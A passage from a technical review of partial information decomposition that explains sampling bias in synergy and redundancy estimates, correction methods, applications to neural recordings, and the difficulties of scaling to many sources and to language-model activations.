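single source:  3 × 3  / (2 × 128 × 0.693) = 0.05 bits
joint:          3 × 15 / (2 × 128 × 0.693) = 0.25 bits
```

The bias of co-information (synergy minus redundancy) is therefore 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.15 bits. In general it is (S − 1)(R − 1)²/(2N ln 2), which is never negative. The bias of synergy exceeds the bias of redundancy by this amount under every definition of PID.

If the sources carry no information, a nonnegative definition puts the estimated redundancy between zero and the smaller single-source estimate. The bias of redundancy is then between 0 and 0.05 bits, and the bias of synergy is between 0.15 and 0.20 bits. The choice of definition only determines where the two biases lie within these ranges.

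Lorenz and colleagues summarise this as a scaling rule in which the bias of synergy grows as S·R²/N and that of redundancy grows at most as S·R/N. Doubling R, the number of bins per source, therefore roughly quadruples the synergy bias and at most doubles the redundancy bias. For MMI, the rule follows from the formula, because the union information is the larger of the two single-source informations. For BROJA, they had no exact expression. They conjectured that the union information has about the same bias as the joint information of two sources that are independent given the target, and their simulations supported this. That joint information depends only on the two source–target tables.

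The simulations used pairs of model neurons with Poisson spike counts and known atoms. With the tens of samples common in neuroscience, the bias was sometimes larger than the quantity being estimated. When the true redundancy was larger than the true synergy, the plugin estimates could show more synergy than redundancy.

The bias also depends on how much information there is. Panzeri and Treves give a more general formula for cases where some combinations never occur:

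```
bias ≈ [ Σ R_m − R − (S − 1) ] / (2N ln 2)
```

Here R_m is the number of source values that can occur with target value m, and the sum runs over all target values. Suppose a source has four values and each occurs with only one of four target values. The sum is then 4 and the bias is −3/(2N ln 2), or −0.02 bits for 128 samples. A four-valued source unrelated to the target has a bias of +0.05 bits.

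This bias affects comparisons across training. Units in an untrained network carry little information about the class label, so almost every combination of bins and labels can occur. After training, the units may be more selective, so that fewer combinations occur and the bias is smaller. A binned analysis with the same number of samples at every checkpoint can then show a fall in synergy that is due only to the fall in bias.

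### The bias of a Gaussian fit

Chance correlations in a sample covariance matrix also inflate estimates of information. With N samples, a linear regression of one variable on d unrelated variables explains, on average, about d/N of that variable's variance. The Gaussian formula converts this to −½ ln(1 − d/N), or about d/(2N) nats of information. Each dimension of the target contributes this much, so the total is about d_target·d_source/(2N) nats.

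Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, provide the basis for a more exact calculation. Chance correlations make a sample covariance matrix look more compressed than the true one, so its determinant is too small on average. For d variables, the bias of its logarithm is close to the sum of ln(1 − k/N) over k from 1 to d. The entropy contains half the log-determinant, so its bias is half as large:

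```
bias of h ≈ ½ Σ ln(1 − k/N) ≈ −d(d + 1)/(4N)  nats
```

Mutual information is h(M) + h(X) − h(M,X). The last term involves the most variables and has the largest negative bias, and subtracting it makes the result too high:

```
bias of I(M;X) ≈ [ (d_M + d_X)(d_M + d_X + 1) − d_M(d_M + 1) − d_X(d_X + 1) ] / (4N)
               = d_M · d_X / (2N)  nats
```

With 20 dimensions for each variable and 256 samples, the bias for a single source is 400/512 = 0.78 nats, or 1.1 bits. The sources together have 40 dimensions, so their joint bias is 2.3 bits. These approximations are slightly low, since the full sum of logarithms gives 1.2 and 2.6 bits. For one-dimensional variables with the same 256 samples, the bias is 0.003 bits per source.

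To leading order, the joint bias equals the sum of the two single-source biases, so synergy and redundancy have the same bias. They first differ in the next term, by d_M·d_X·d_Y/(2N²) nats. With all terms included, synergy has 0.12 bits more bias than redundancy at 256 samples and 0.64 bits more at 128. Lorenz and colleagues describe the Gaussian bias as highly uneven too, but this applies mainly when there are few samples per dimension. In discrete data, the gap between the two biases shrinks only in proportion to 1/N.

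Unlike in the discrete case, the bias of Gaussian mutual information does not depend on the true amount of information. If the data are Gaussian and an analyst fits Gaussians to the same number of samples at two checkpoints, the bias cancels in the difference in joint information between them.

Two published formulas for the correction contain errors that would carry over into an implementation. Venkatesh and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues for the bias of Gaussian entropy but omit the factor ½ before the sum of log(1 − k/n). In the example above, their printed formula would subtract 5.2 bits from the joint information instead of 2.6. Their corrected estimates came close to the true values in simulations, so the error may be only in the printed text. Cai and colleagues give the bias the wrong sign in their simplified formula for a fixed number of dimensions.

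### Estimating the bias from the data

The analytic bias formulas cover mutual information but not BROJA's union information, so correcting the atoms requires estimating the bias from the data. Lorenz and colleagues tested several ways to do this.

Quadratic extrapolation uses the fact that the bias of a discrete estimate shrinks smoothly as the sample grows. The analyst computes the decomposition on all samples, on halves and on quarters, fits a quadratic function of 1/N to each quantity and reads off its value at 1/N = 0. With the average over halves and the average over quarters, the result is

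```
I(∞) = [ 8·I(N) − 6·I(N/2) + I(N/4) ] / 3
```

If the three estimates are 0.35, 0.60 and 1.10 bits, the corrected value is 0.10 bits. Lorenz and colleagues repeated this for 20 random partitions and averaged the results. The method works poorly for Gaussian fits because their bias contains logarithms and is not a polynomial in 1/N.

Shuffle subtraction randomly reassigns the target values to the samples, which destroys all information the sources carry about the target but leaves the relation between the sources intact. Every atom should then be zero, so the value the estimator returns for each atom is an estimate of its bias. The analyst averages these values over 20 shuffles and subtracts the average from the original estimate.

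Panzeri and Treves criticised shuffling in 1996 because it allows combinations that never occur in the real data. In the example where each source value occurs with only one target value, the real bias is −0.02 bits, but the shuffled data have a bias of +0.05 bits. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.07 bits too low. This is a problem for units that respond to only a few classes.

Bias can also be estimated by resampling, which keeps the amount of information close to that in the data. The analyst fits a distribution, draws N new samples from it, and decomposes the information in them. The estimated bias is the average over 20 such datasets minus the value for the fitted distribution. This works well for Gaussian fits, but for discrete data it errs in the same direction as quadratic extrapolation, and by more.

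The merged correction averages two bias estimates whose errors tend to have opposite signs. For discrete data, the two estimates come from quadratic extrapolation, which usually removes too little bias, and shuffle subtraction, which usually removes too much. Their weights depend on the ratio of joint information to target entropy, and Lorenz and colleagues tuned them on simulations with known answers. For Gaussian fits, the merged correction weights shuffling and resampling equally.

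All four methods corrected the synergy and the three mutual informations, then obtained the other atoms by subtraction so that the atoms still sum to the corrected mutual informations. A corrected atom can be slightly negative. Setting these negative values to zero would reintroduce an upward bias in any average over many pairs.

The merged correction performed best. In simulations with 512 samples, it kept discrete estimates accurate with up to six bins per variable, compared with two without a correction. For Gaussian fits, it reduced errors of several bits to about 0.1 bits or less. But the weights for discrete data come from simulated spike counts and may not suit network activations. An analyst can report the extrapolation and shuffling results separately, since Lorenz and colleagues found that together they give reasonable bounds on the synergy.

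### The proportional correction

Venkatesh and colleagues had proposed the first correction for Gaussian PID. They calculated the bias of the joint information and assumed that the union information is too high by the same percentage:

```
corrected I∪ = I∪ × ( 1 − bias of joint information / estimated joint information )
```

They called the method heuristic, and in their own tests, which used ten dimensions per variable, it appeared to work.

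Lorenz and colleagues reject the assumption because the union information depends on fewer covariances and has a smaller bias. For example, suppose the true joint information is 10 bits and the true union information is 8 bits, but limited sampling raises the estimates to 12.6 and 9.2 bits. The bias is 21% of the joint estimate, so the method also subtracts 21% from the union estimate, which leaves 7.3 bits instead of 8. This makes the synergy 2.7 bits instead of 2, and the redundancy is also 0.7 bits too high.

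In simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, the remaining error was sometimes 30–40% of the true joint information, and it persisted in large samples. The error also varies with sample size, so it can distort comparisons such as the one Venkatesh and colleagues made in mice between changed and repeated images. Because changes are rarer than repeats, such a comparison needs the same number of flashes in both conditions.

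### Five neural datasets

Lorenz and colleagues then applied their corrections to real recordings. The first three datasets are the recordings of neuron pairs described earlier, which they decomposed with discrete BROJA. The fourth consists of functional MRI signals from 100 people at rest, which they decomposed with Gaussian BROJA. Its target is the activity of 20 brain regions, and its sources are the activity of two other sets of 20 regions one frame earlier. The fifth consists of the magnetic recordings from 30 people described earlier, for which they used the stimulus angle as the target and the MMI definition.

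The fourth column of the table gives the bias removed from synergy as a percentage of the synergy that remained. The last column shows whether synergy exceeded redundancy only before the correction.

| Recording | Settings | Samples | Synergy bias | Excess synergy only before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | S = 2, R = 3 | 140 | 60% | Yes |
| Mouse hippocampus | S = 12, R = 2 | 870 | 200% | No |
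| Monkey auditory cortex | S = 399, R = 2 | 43,092 | 800% | Yes |
| Human functional MRI | d = 20 | 256 | 35% | No |
| Human visual areas | S = 3, R = 3 | 519–864 | 1,669% | Yes |

A large sample does not by itself prevent bias. The monkey recording has by far the most samples, but only 108 for each of its 399 sounds, and its plugin synergy was about nine times the corrected value. Correction hardly changed redundancy in any of the three neuron datasets. In the functional MRI data, the bias in redundancy was about 10% of the corrected value.

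The fifth dataset has three sources, which makes the problem worse because the bias of the synergy among all three grows as S·R³/N. The plugin estimates suggested that synergy and redundancy were both present, with synergy larger, but neither was significant after correction.

The evidence that the corrections work is good. In the three neuron datasets, the different methods gave similar results, and using only half the data barely changed the corrected estimates but did change the plugin estimates. The fifth dataset allows a direct test, because brain activity before the stimulus appears cannot contain information about its angle. Plugin estimates still showed information there, and the corrections removed it.

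Data from the same participants provide a check on the Gaussian formula. A further analysis used three large groups of brain areas, 98 areas in total, as the sources. For a one-dimensional target and 700 trials, the formula predicts a joint bias of 98/1,400 = 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits, which is close to the plugin estimate of about 0.1 bits before the stimulus. After the stimulus, the corrected estimates showed significant redundancy among the groups but little or no synergy.

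Some synergy remained in all three neuron datasets after shuffle subtraction, which tends to remove too much. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that this synergy is genuine. If the samples are independent, their test rules out limited sampling as the source, but binning could still have created the synergy, since more samples would not remove that effect.

### How many samples are enough

From their simulations, Lorenz and colleagues derive two rules of thumb for when the corrections leave only small errors:

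```
discrete:  N > 4·S·R²
Gaussian:  N > 12·d        (target and both sources have d dimensions each)
```

The discrete rule amounts to four samples per entry of the joint table, and the Gaussian rule to four samples per dimension, with dimensions summed over all three variables. Both assume that the analyst applies a correction. With four samples per entry, the uncorrected joint information can still be biased by up to 0.18 bits.

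For two units with four bins each and a target with ten classes, the discrete rule requires 640 samples. If the target is the next token and there are 50,000 possible tokens, it requires 3.2 million samples. A layer of 4,096 units contains 8.4 million pairs, but averaging over them does not reduce the requirement, because the bias has the same sign in nearly all of them.

Using whole layers as discrete sources is infeasible. Even with two bins per unit, a layer of 4,096 units has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, and for ten classes the required sample size has 2,468 digits.

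If the target and both sources are Gaussian vectors of 4,096 activations each, the rule requires 49,152 samples. The separate minimum for inverting the covariance matrices is the dimension of the target plus that of the larger source, or 8,192 samples. That is enough for redundancy and unique information, but synergy also requires the covariance matrix of all three variables, so N must exceed 12,288. When N is between 8,192 and 12,288, the plugin synergy is infinite even though the plugin redundancy is finite.

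At 49,152 samples, the uncorrected joint information has a bias of about 565 bits, but the results of Cai and colleagues imply that the estimated entropy of all 12,288 variables varies by only about 0.5 bits between datasets. Repeating the experiment would therefore give nearly the same wrong answer each time, and narrow error bars would not show how large the bias is.

Lorenz and colleagues tested the Gaussian rule with far fewer dimensions, so using it at this scale is an extrapolation. A 1% error in the estimated bias would exceed 5 bits. Reducing the dimension is safer, and 10,000 samples allow about 830 dimensions per variable. Assuming a simple structure for the covariance matrix cannot generally replace this reduction. Cai and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the log-determinant consistently when there are more variables than samples, even if all variables are independent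 and have the same variance.

### A correction of 127 bits

The largest test so far is the functional MRI analysis by Sheelo and colleagues described earlier, whose target was the visual area hV4. The three variables had between 2,813 and 3,704 dimensions in total, and there were fewer than 10,000 images per participant. The correction used 20 shuffled and 20 resampled datasets for each participant and target.

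The table gives averages over the eight participants in bits.

| Target | Joint information, before | after | Synergy, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hV4 | 242.2 | 115.1 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| Right hV4 | 240.7 | 116.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 |

More than half of the estimated joint information and about two thirds of the estimated synergy were bias. After correction, redundancy was the largest atom, at about 52 bits for each target.

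Sheelo and colleagues subtracted the analytic bias from the mutual informations and used shuffling and resampling only for the union information. To check the result, they shuffled the targets once more and treated the shuffled data as a new experiment. For left hV4, the uncorrected joint information in the shuffled data was 127.2 bits, almost equal to the 127.1 bits that the correction had removed from the real data. Synergy was the largest atom in these data, although every atom should have been zero.

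With the full correction, the average atoms in the shuffled data were about 1 bit from zero. The error came from resampling, which removed too little from the union information. With shuffling alone, the averages were within 0.11 bits of zero. The test used data without any information, where shuffling should work best, so it does not show that shuffling is the better method for real data.

The study also has only about three samples per dimension, fewer than the four required by the sample-size rule. At this ratio, the short formula for the bias is no longer accurate. For the first participant's left hV4, it gives 114 bits, while the full sum of logarithms gives 140. Sheelo and colleagues warn that conclusions about the brain would require testing the correction at these sample sizes, checking whether the responses are Gaussian, and accounting for the different sizes of the regions. The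 analytic correction is exact only for Gaussian data, so the remaining 115 bits could contain bias if the responses are not Gaussian.

### Tokens from the same text are not independent

All the formulas and rules above assume N independent samples. Tokens from one text are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and a style, and a language model computes each activation partly from earlier tokens. If a source and a target both change slowly, they can rise and fall together by chance over hundreds of tokens. Treating those tokens as independent overstates the evidence for a relationship, because together they are closer to a single observation.

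A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let each text contribute m tokens, and let ρ_M and ρ_X be the correlations between two tokens of the same text for the target and for the source. If the two variables are unrelated, their sample correlation varies as much as it would with

```
N_eff = N / [ 1 + (m − 1)·ρ_M·ρ_X ]
```

independent samples. With 50,000 tokens from 500 texts and correlations of 0.3, N_eff is about 5,000. If both correlations were 1, it would be 500, the number of texts. If either were zero, it would be 50,000, so the problem arises only when both the source and the target are correlated within texts.

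The 50,000 tokens appear to satisfy the Gaussian rule for a layer of 4,096 units, and the covariance matrices can be inverted. But the bias is about ten times what the formula gives for 50,000 samples. The usual corrections do not fix this:

- Shuffling individual tokens destroys the correlations within each text, so it estimates the bias for 50,000 independent samples and removes about a tenth of the real bias.
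- Resampling draws independent samples from the fitted distribution and has the same fault.
- Extrapolation from random halves removes too little, because each half contains tokens from the same 500 texts. N_eff falls only from about 5,000 to 4,600, so the estimate hardly changes.

The same question applies to the functional MRI recordings of Lorenz and colleagues. The 256 frames cover 184 seconds, and the preprocessing kept only frequencies between 0.008 and 0.09 Hz. A signal in that band has only about 30 independent values in that time (twice the bandwidth times the duration). All the corrections treated the 256 frames as independent samples, so their agreement does not show that they removed all the bias.

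For time series, Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing the corrected estimate with one from data shuffled in whole blocks, which keeps the order within each block. For a language model, the natural block is a text. The analyst pairs the source activations from one text with the target values from another of the same length, and splits the data by text when extrapolating. This preserves the slow changes that cause the additional bias. It also preserves any dependence on a token's position in the text, so subtracting the shuffled estimate would remove information that the source and target share because both vary with position. Taking a single token from each text avoids the additional bias if the texts are independent, but reduces the sample size to the number of texts.

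## More than two sources

Most of the estimators and sample-size rules so far are for two sources, but a layer of a network has hundreds or thousands of units. With three or more sources, the same information can be both redundant and synergistic. For example, unit 1 alone may carry information that units 2 and 3 provide only together. Williams and Beer arranged all such possibilities in an ordered set, the redundancy lattice.

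### The lattice for three sources

With three sources, numbered 1, 2 and 3, an observer may have any of seven groups: {1}, {2}, {3}, {12}, {13}, {23} or {123}. The label of an atom lists the smallest groups that provide its information, so {1}{23} is the information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. A label never contains both a group and a larger group that includes it. Anyone who has sources 1 and 2 also has source 1, so {1}{12} would mean the same as {1}. Of the 127 possible collections of groups, 18 satisfy this rule.

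| Atoms | Who can obtain the information |
|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | Anyone with at least one source |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | Anyone with either of two particular sources |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | Anyone with one particular source or with both of the others |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Only someone with that source |
| {12}{13}{23} | Anyone with at least two sources |
| {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} | Anyone with either of two particular pairs |
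| {12}, {13}, {23} | Only someone with that pair |
| {123} | Only someone with all three sources |

One collection lies below another if every group in the higher one contains a group from the lower one. For example, {1}{2} lies below {1}{23}, because {1} contains itself and {23} contains {2}. Neither {1} nor {2} lies below the other.

A definition of PID assigns a redundancy R to each collection, which is the information that every group in it provides. This total includes the atom with the same label and all atoms below it. Möbius inversion recovers the atoms by starting at the bottom of the lattice and subtracting what lies below:

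```
atom(α) = R(α) − Σ atom(β)      over all β below α
```

For {1}{23}, this becomes

```
atom({1}{23}) = R({1}{23}) − R({1}{2}) − R({1}{3}) + R({1}{2}{3})
```

The last term is positive because both subtracted terms contain it.

MMI extends easily to any collection of source groups, with redundancy defined as the smallest mutual information between any one group and the target. For three readings of a standard normal target, each with independent noise of unit variance, one reading carries 0.50 bits about the target, two carry 0.79 and all three carry 1.00. Möbius inversion assigns 0.50 bits to {1}{2}{3}, 0.29 bits to {12}{13}{23} and 0.21 bits to {123}. The other 15 atoms are zero.

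### Three obstacles

For n sources, the number of atoms is the Dedekind number minus two. Dedekind numbers count the collections of groups of sources in which no group contains another. The two that PID does not use are the empty collection and the collection whose only group is empty. The last row of the table extends the rule of four samples per table entry to more sources, assuming ten classes and four bins per source.

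| Sources | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4 | 18 | 166 | 7,579 | 7,828,352 | 2,414,682,040,996 |
| Samples | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 40,960 | 163,840 | 655,360 |

Mathematicians know the exact number of atoms only for up to nine sources. For 1,024 sources, the number has more than 10³⁰⁶ digits. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which decomposes the information that several variables at one time carry about several variables at a later time, squares the number of atoms, giving 16 for two variables and 27,556 for four.

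The second obstacle is the number of samples required, which grows much more slowly than the number of atoms but still reaches 42 million for ten sources. The bias of the highest-order synergy grows at the same rate as the sample requirement. A Gaussian fit needs far fewer samples but does not change the number of atoms.

The third obstacle would remain even with unlimited data and computing power, because BROJA does not define some of the redundancies. With three sources, 7 of the 18 redundancies are ordinary mutual informations. BROJA defines another 9 if we treat each group of sources as a single vector-valued source. The remaining two, {1}{2}{3} and {12}{13}{23}, involve three groups at once, which BROJA does not cover.

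Daniel Chicharro extended the minimisation behind BROJA to three sources, and *MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) implements this extension in software for discrete variables. The software minimises the joint information that all three sources, and each pair of them, carry about the target, while keeping every source–target distribution fixed. With a two-source solver, it can recover all the atoms, but Makkeh and colleagues note that some atoms can be negative when the variables depend on each other deterministically.

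To see why, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ = X₁ xor X₂, and let the target be all three bits. Any two of these bits determine the third, so the target has two bits of entropy. Any two sources are independent and together determine the target, so each pair is equivalent to the two-bit copy, for which BROJA gives no redundancy. Each source therefore provides one bit that neither of the others provides alone but that the other two provide together. This puts one bit in each of the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}. These sum to three bits, but the total is only two, so the remaining atoms must sum to −1 bit. MMI avoids this negative sum by assigning one bit to {1}{2}{3} and one to {12}{13}{23}, but it counts independent sources as fully redundant.

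Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, proved a wider inconsistency for more than three sources and proposed measures of unique information and synergy that do not use the lattice. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argued that no choice of definition can solve the problem. They built two three-source systems from fair bits, in which every group of sources either determines a given bit of the target or carries no information about it. The labels therefore determine the atoms without any formula for redundancy. Both systems have the same three one-bit atoms as the example above, but the sources carry three bits about the target in one system and two in the other, so atoms assigned this way cannot determine the total. MMI atoms always add up to the total, but they do not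 follow this reading of the labels.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proved that three properties of ordinary mutual information also conflict. No PID can at once be nonnegative, unaffected by invertible transformations and consistent with a chain rule for the target, which would let an analyst decompose a target one part at a time. A definition for many sources must give up at least one of these properties.

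### All atoms for up to five sources

*The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) makes the inversion much faster. Standard software builds the whole lattice and solves for one atom after another, which in practice works only up to three sources. But every atom is a sum of redundancies multiplied by 1, −1 or 0, as in the formula for {1}{23}, and the paper gives a rule for finding each coefficient directly from the labels of the atom and the redundancy. The coefficients depend only on the number of sources, so they can be calculated once and reused for any dataset. For five sources, the calculation took less than an hour on a laptop, and the result fits into 400 kilobytes because about 99.5% of the coefficients are zero. For six sources, Jansma and colleagues estimate that the result would take up more than 400 gigabytes.

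The sources in their first application were the strengths of the brain's electrical activity in five frequency bands. The target was each location's position on a scale that summarises how brain regions are connected. They had 8,000 locations, split every variable at its median and used MMI. Computing all 7,579 atoms took less than a minute. Of these, 27 passed a significance test that allowed for the similarity of neighbouring locations but not for the number of tests.

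MMI limits what such an analysis can find. Each redundancy equals the mutual information of a single group, so the nonzero atoms are the gaps between these mutual informations when sorted by size, and they can be computed without the lattice. Five sources form 31 groups, so at most 31 of the 7,579 atoms can be nonzero in any dataset. Jansma and colleagues report that the delta band appears by itself in 12 of the 27 labels and the theta and beta bands in none, and suggest that theta and beta contribute more synergistically. Under MMI, however, a source appears by itself in a nonzero atom only if its own information is large enough, so this pattern mainly shows that delta was the most informative band on its own.

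The fast transform also doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. In a second application, Jansma and colleagues used ΦID to study how each four-part chord in music by Bach and Corelli predicts the next. Each part has 13 possible states, so two successive chords have 13⁸, or about 816 million, joint states, far more than there are chord changes in the scores. To correct for bias, they subtracted the average value obtained from shuffled chord sequences, but this cannot recover the details of a probability table that is almost empty.

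### Computing only chosen atoms

An analyst who wants only the synergy of all the sources together does not need the rest of the lattice. For three sources it is

```
atom({123}) = I(M;X₁,X₂,X₃) − R({12}) − R({13}) − R({23})
              + R({12}{13}) + R({12}{23}) + R({13}{23})
              − R({12}{13}{23})
```

Jansma and colleagues give the general formula for n sources, which uses 2ⁿ redundancies, or 1,024 for ten sources. The printed formula has the wrong overall sign when n is odd. Under MMI, ten sources require only 11 mutual informations, because the atom is the joint information minus the largest information that any nine of them provide. The redundancy shared by all single sources is even easier to compute because it is the lowest atom in the lattice, so there is nothing to subtract.

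Most of the information can lie outside these two atoms. With ten of the noisy readings described above, the joint information is 1.73 bits, of which 0.50 bits are the redundancy of all ten and 0.07 bits are the synergy of all ten. The remaining 1.16 bits belong to atoms in between, such as information that any two readings provide but no single reading does.

### Averages over all atoms

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, compute averages over the whole lattice without computing any atom. (The paper's earlier title called these quantities Shannon invariants.) They start by counting how many single sources provide each atom, which they call its degree of redundancy. It is 3 for {1}{2}{3}, 1 for {1}{23} and 0 for {12}{13}. The mutual information between source 1 and the target is the sum of all atoms that source 1 provides alone. Adding up the single-source informations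 therefore counts each atom as many times as its degree, and dividing by the joint information gives the average:

```
r̄ = Σ I(M;Xᵢ) / I(M;X₁,…,Xₙ)
```

The degree of vulnerability counts the sources that an atom cannot do without. It is 3 for {123}, 1 for {12}{13}, where only source 1 is indispensable, and 0 for {1}{23}. Its average is

```
v̄ = Σ [ I(M;X₁,…,Xₙ) − I(M; all sources except Xᵢ) ] / I(M;X₁,…,Xₙ)
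```

Computing both averages for 1,024 attention heads requires 2,049 mutual information values. Neither average depends on a definition of redundancy, but interpreting them assumes that atoms are nonnegative and add up to the total.

However, different systems can have the same average. With two sources, r̄ equals 1 + (R − S) / I(M;X,Y), so redundancy and synergy can cancel, as they do in co-information. The bit example from the beginning, with one bit each of redundancy, unique information and synergy, has an r̄ of 1, as does a system with only unique information. If r̄ is below 1 and no atom is negative, at least a fraction 1 − r̄ of the information is unavailable from any single source.

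Gutknecht and colleagues tested the averages on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of five neurons, and each neuron had eight possible output levels. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and every run. When they set one neuron at a time to zero, accuracy tended to fall most for the neurons that contributed most to v̄, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers. They also trained a layer with one random neuron silenced at each step, and its vulnerability fell by about two orders of magnitude. Removing a neuron from that layer then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in the standard networks. This is good evidence that v̄ measures something the network depends on, at least in layers this small.

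They also applied the averages to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, with up to 2,048 units per layer as sources and the input image as the target. Vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error, probably because the layers are so wide that 2,047 units can still distinguish all the training images after one is removed. The averages require fewer mutual informations, but each one is as hard to estimate as before. The joint information, which is the denominator of r̄, usually has the largest upward bias, and this makes r̄ too low.

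The O-information is a related measure that treats all variables alike, with no target. It is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when synergy outweighs redundancy, so it can be zero even when both are large.

### An estimator for dynamical systems

Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, extend BROJA's minimisation to many sources and many targets. The sources X are the units of a system at one time, and the targets Y are its units at a later time. Among all distributions that keep every pair (Xᵢ,Yⱼ) as observed, the method finds the one with the smallest joint information, W. The surplus of the real system is its M-information:

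```
W = min I_Q(X;Y)      over all Q with the observed pairs (Xᵢ,Yⱼ)
M-information = I(X;Y) − W
```

With two sources and one target variable, these are BROJA's union information and synergy. The general version relies on four assumptions:

1. Lower-order information depends only on the distributions of the pairs (Xᵢ,Yⱼ).
2. Neither lower-order nor higher-order information is negative.
3. Some distribution with the same pairs has no higher-order information.
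4. The past and future states are jointly Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix, and a search over Gaussian distributions comes close enough to the true minimum.

The third assumption is hard to verify. If it fails, M-information is only a lower bound on higher-order information. A Gaussian search that misses the true minimum also makes M-information too low. Under these assumptions, the minimisation is convex with a unique solution, so it remains practical for large systems. But the result is a single number that does not separate pairs from triples or larger groups. Like any Gaussian fit, the method also misses xor-like synergy.

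In simulations with random covariance matrices, Liardi and colleagues found that the error of W was below 1% with 10,000 samples for every system size they tried. The relative error of M-information can be larger, because M-information is the joint information minus W. If the joint information is 10 bits and W is 9 bits, a 1% error in W changes M-information by 9%. Liardi and colleagues also used the proportional bias correction, which Lorenz and colleagues later found leaves substantial errors.

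In recordings from 128 electrodes on a macaque's brain, M-information was higher when the animal was awake than when it was asleep or sedated, while W did not differ significantly. Measuring the two separately was useful because a measure of their balance would not have shown which one had changed. Although there were 128 electrodes, the analysis averaged over pairs of them. In mice making visual decisions, groups of up to 11 recording sites gave stronger effects than pairs.

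### Pairs and small subsets

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, which form 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs. Decomposing every pair is feasible and common in studies of language models. Each decomposition has four atoms and requires only the joint distribution of two sources and the target.

Analyzing sources in pairs can miss information that three sources carry together, as three-bit parity shows. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be independent fair bits, and let the target be 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If an observer knows only X₁ and X₂, the target still depends on X₃, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds for the other pairs. Every atom of every pair is therefore zero, although the three sources together carry one bit about the target, all of it in the atom {123}. More samples or a better estimator would not help, because the true values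 for the pairs are zero.

Pairs can also overstate synergy. Using the lattice, we can write the synergy of sources 1 and 2 as a sum of five atoms of the three-source system:

```
S(1,2) = {12} + {12}{13} + {12}{23} + {12}{13}{23} + {3}{12}
```

The last atom is information that source 3 carries by itself. Suppose the target is X₁ xor X₂ and a third unit has already computed it, so X₃ equals the target. Sources 1 and 2 then have one bit of synergy as a pair, although source 3 is enough to determine the target. This could be common in deep networks, where later units combine the outputs of earlier ones.

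The table compares the pairwise averages with other summaries for four systems. All values are in bits except r̄ and v̄. The pairwise column gives redundancy before the slash and synergy after it. That column and the last one use MMI.

| System | Average over pairs | r̄ | v̄ | Synergy of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit parity | 0 / 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Three copies of a fair bit | 1 / 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
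| Three noisy readings | 0.50 / 0.29 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Xor and a unit that computes it | 0 / 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third system, each pair has 0.29 bits of synergy, but it is the same atom, {12}{13}{23}, in all three pairs. Adding up the pairs would count it three times and give 0.88 bits instead of 0.29. A pairwise average can still rank units by how often they take part in two-unit synergy. Riedl and Rosas interpret the attention-head results this way, as a measure of how dense pairwise synergy is.

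Analyzing triplets would detect three-bit parity but not four-bit parity, because subsets of k sources miss any synergy that needs more than k. The 1,024 heads form 178 million triplets, so analysts may have to decompose a random sample. A sample of 10,000 estimates the average well if synergy is widespread. If all the synergy is in one triplet, the sample has about one chance in 18,000 of including it.

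### Two groups of units

Another option is to divide all the units into two groups and treat each group as one vector-valued source. This removes the first and third obstacles, because there are only four atoms and BROJA applies. For Gaussian data, the closed form described earlier makes the calculation fast. The estimate includes any interaction between the groups, however many units it involves. In three-bit parity, every division into two groups gives the correct one bit of synergy.

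Grouping hides how the units within a group interact, and the result can depend entirely on where the boundary is. Let X₁ to X₄ be independent fair bits and let the target consist of two bits:

```
M = [ X₁ xor X₂,  X₃ xor X₄ ]
```

If the groups are {12} and {34}, each determines one bit of the target, and BROJA gives two bits of unique information and no synergy. If the groups are {13} and {24}, neither carries any information alone, and both bits are synergy. The network and the definition are the same in both cases. A Gaussian fit would give zero for both groupings.

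The result is easier to interpret when the groups follow a natural boundary, such as the one between the brain's hemispheres in the functional MRI study by Sheelo and colleagues. The heads of one layer have no such boundary, and 1,024 units can form about 2 × 10³⁰⁶ pairs of equal groups. An analyst can repeat the decomposition for many random divisions and report the spread. In the four-bit example, the three possible divisions into equal groups give synergies of 0, 2 and 2 bits, and the average of 1.33 bits matches none of them.

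## How studies of trained networks prepare their data

A transformer layer outputs thousands of numbers for every token, so most studies replace each source with a summary before estimating synergy and redundancy. The summary may be the norm of a vector, a few principal components, a cluster label or a classifier's output. The decomposition then applies to the summary, and more samples or a better estimator can't recover the information it leaves out.

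### What a summary can do to the atoms

Let T and K be independent fair bits, let T be the target, and let the sources be

```
X₁ = (T, T xor K)      X₂ = K
```

X₁ contains T, so it has one bit of unique information, and there is no synergy. Dropping the first coordinate of X₁ leaves T xor K. This bit and K are each independent of T, but together they determine it. Dropping the coordinate has therefore turned the unique bit into a bit of synergy without changing the network.

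Principal component analysis can drop this coordinate because it keeps the directions with the largest variance, without using the target. If the network codes T as ±1 and T xor K as ±10, the first principal component is T xor K. An analyst who keeps only that component will find one bit of synergy.

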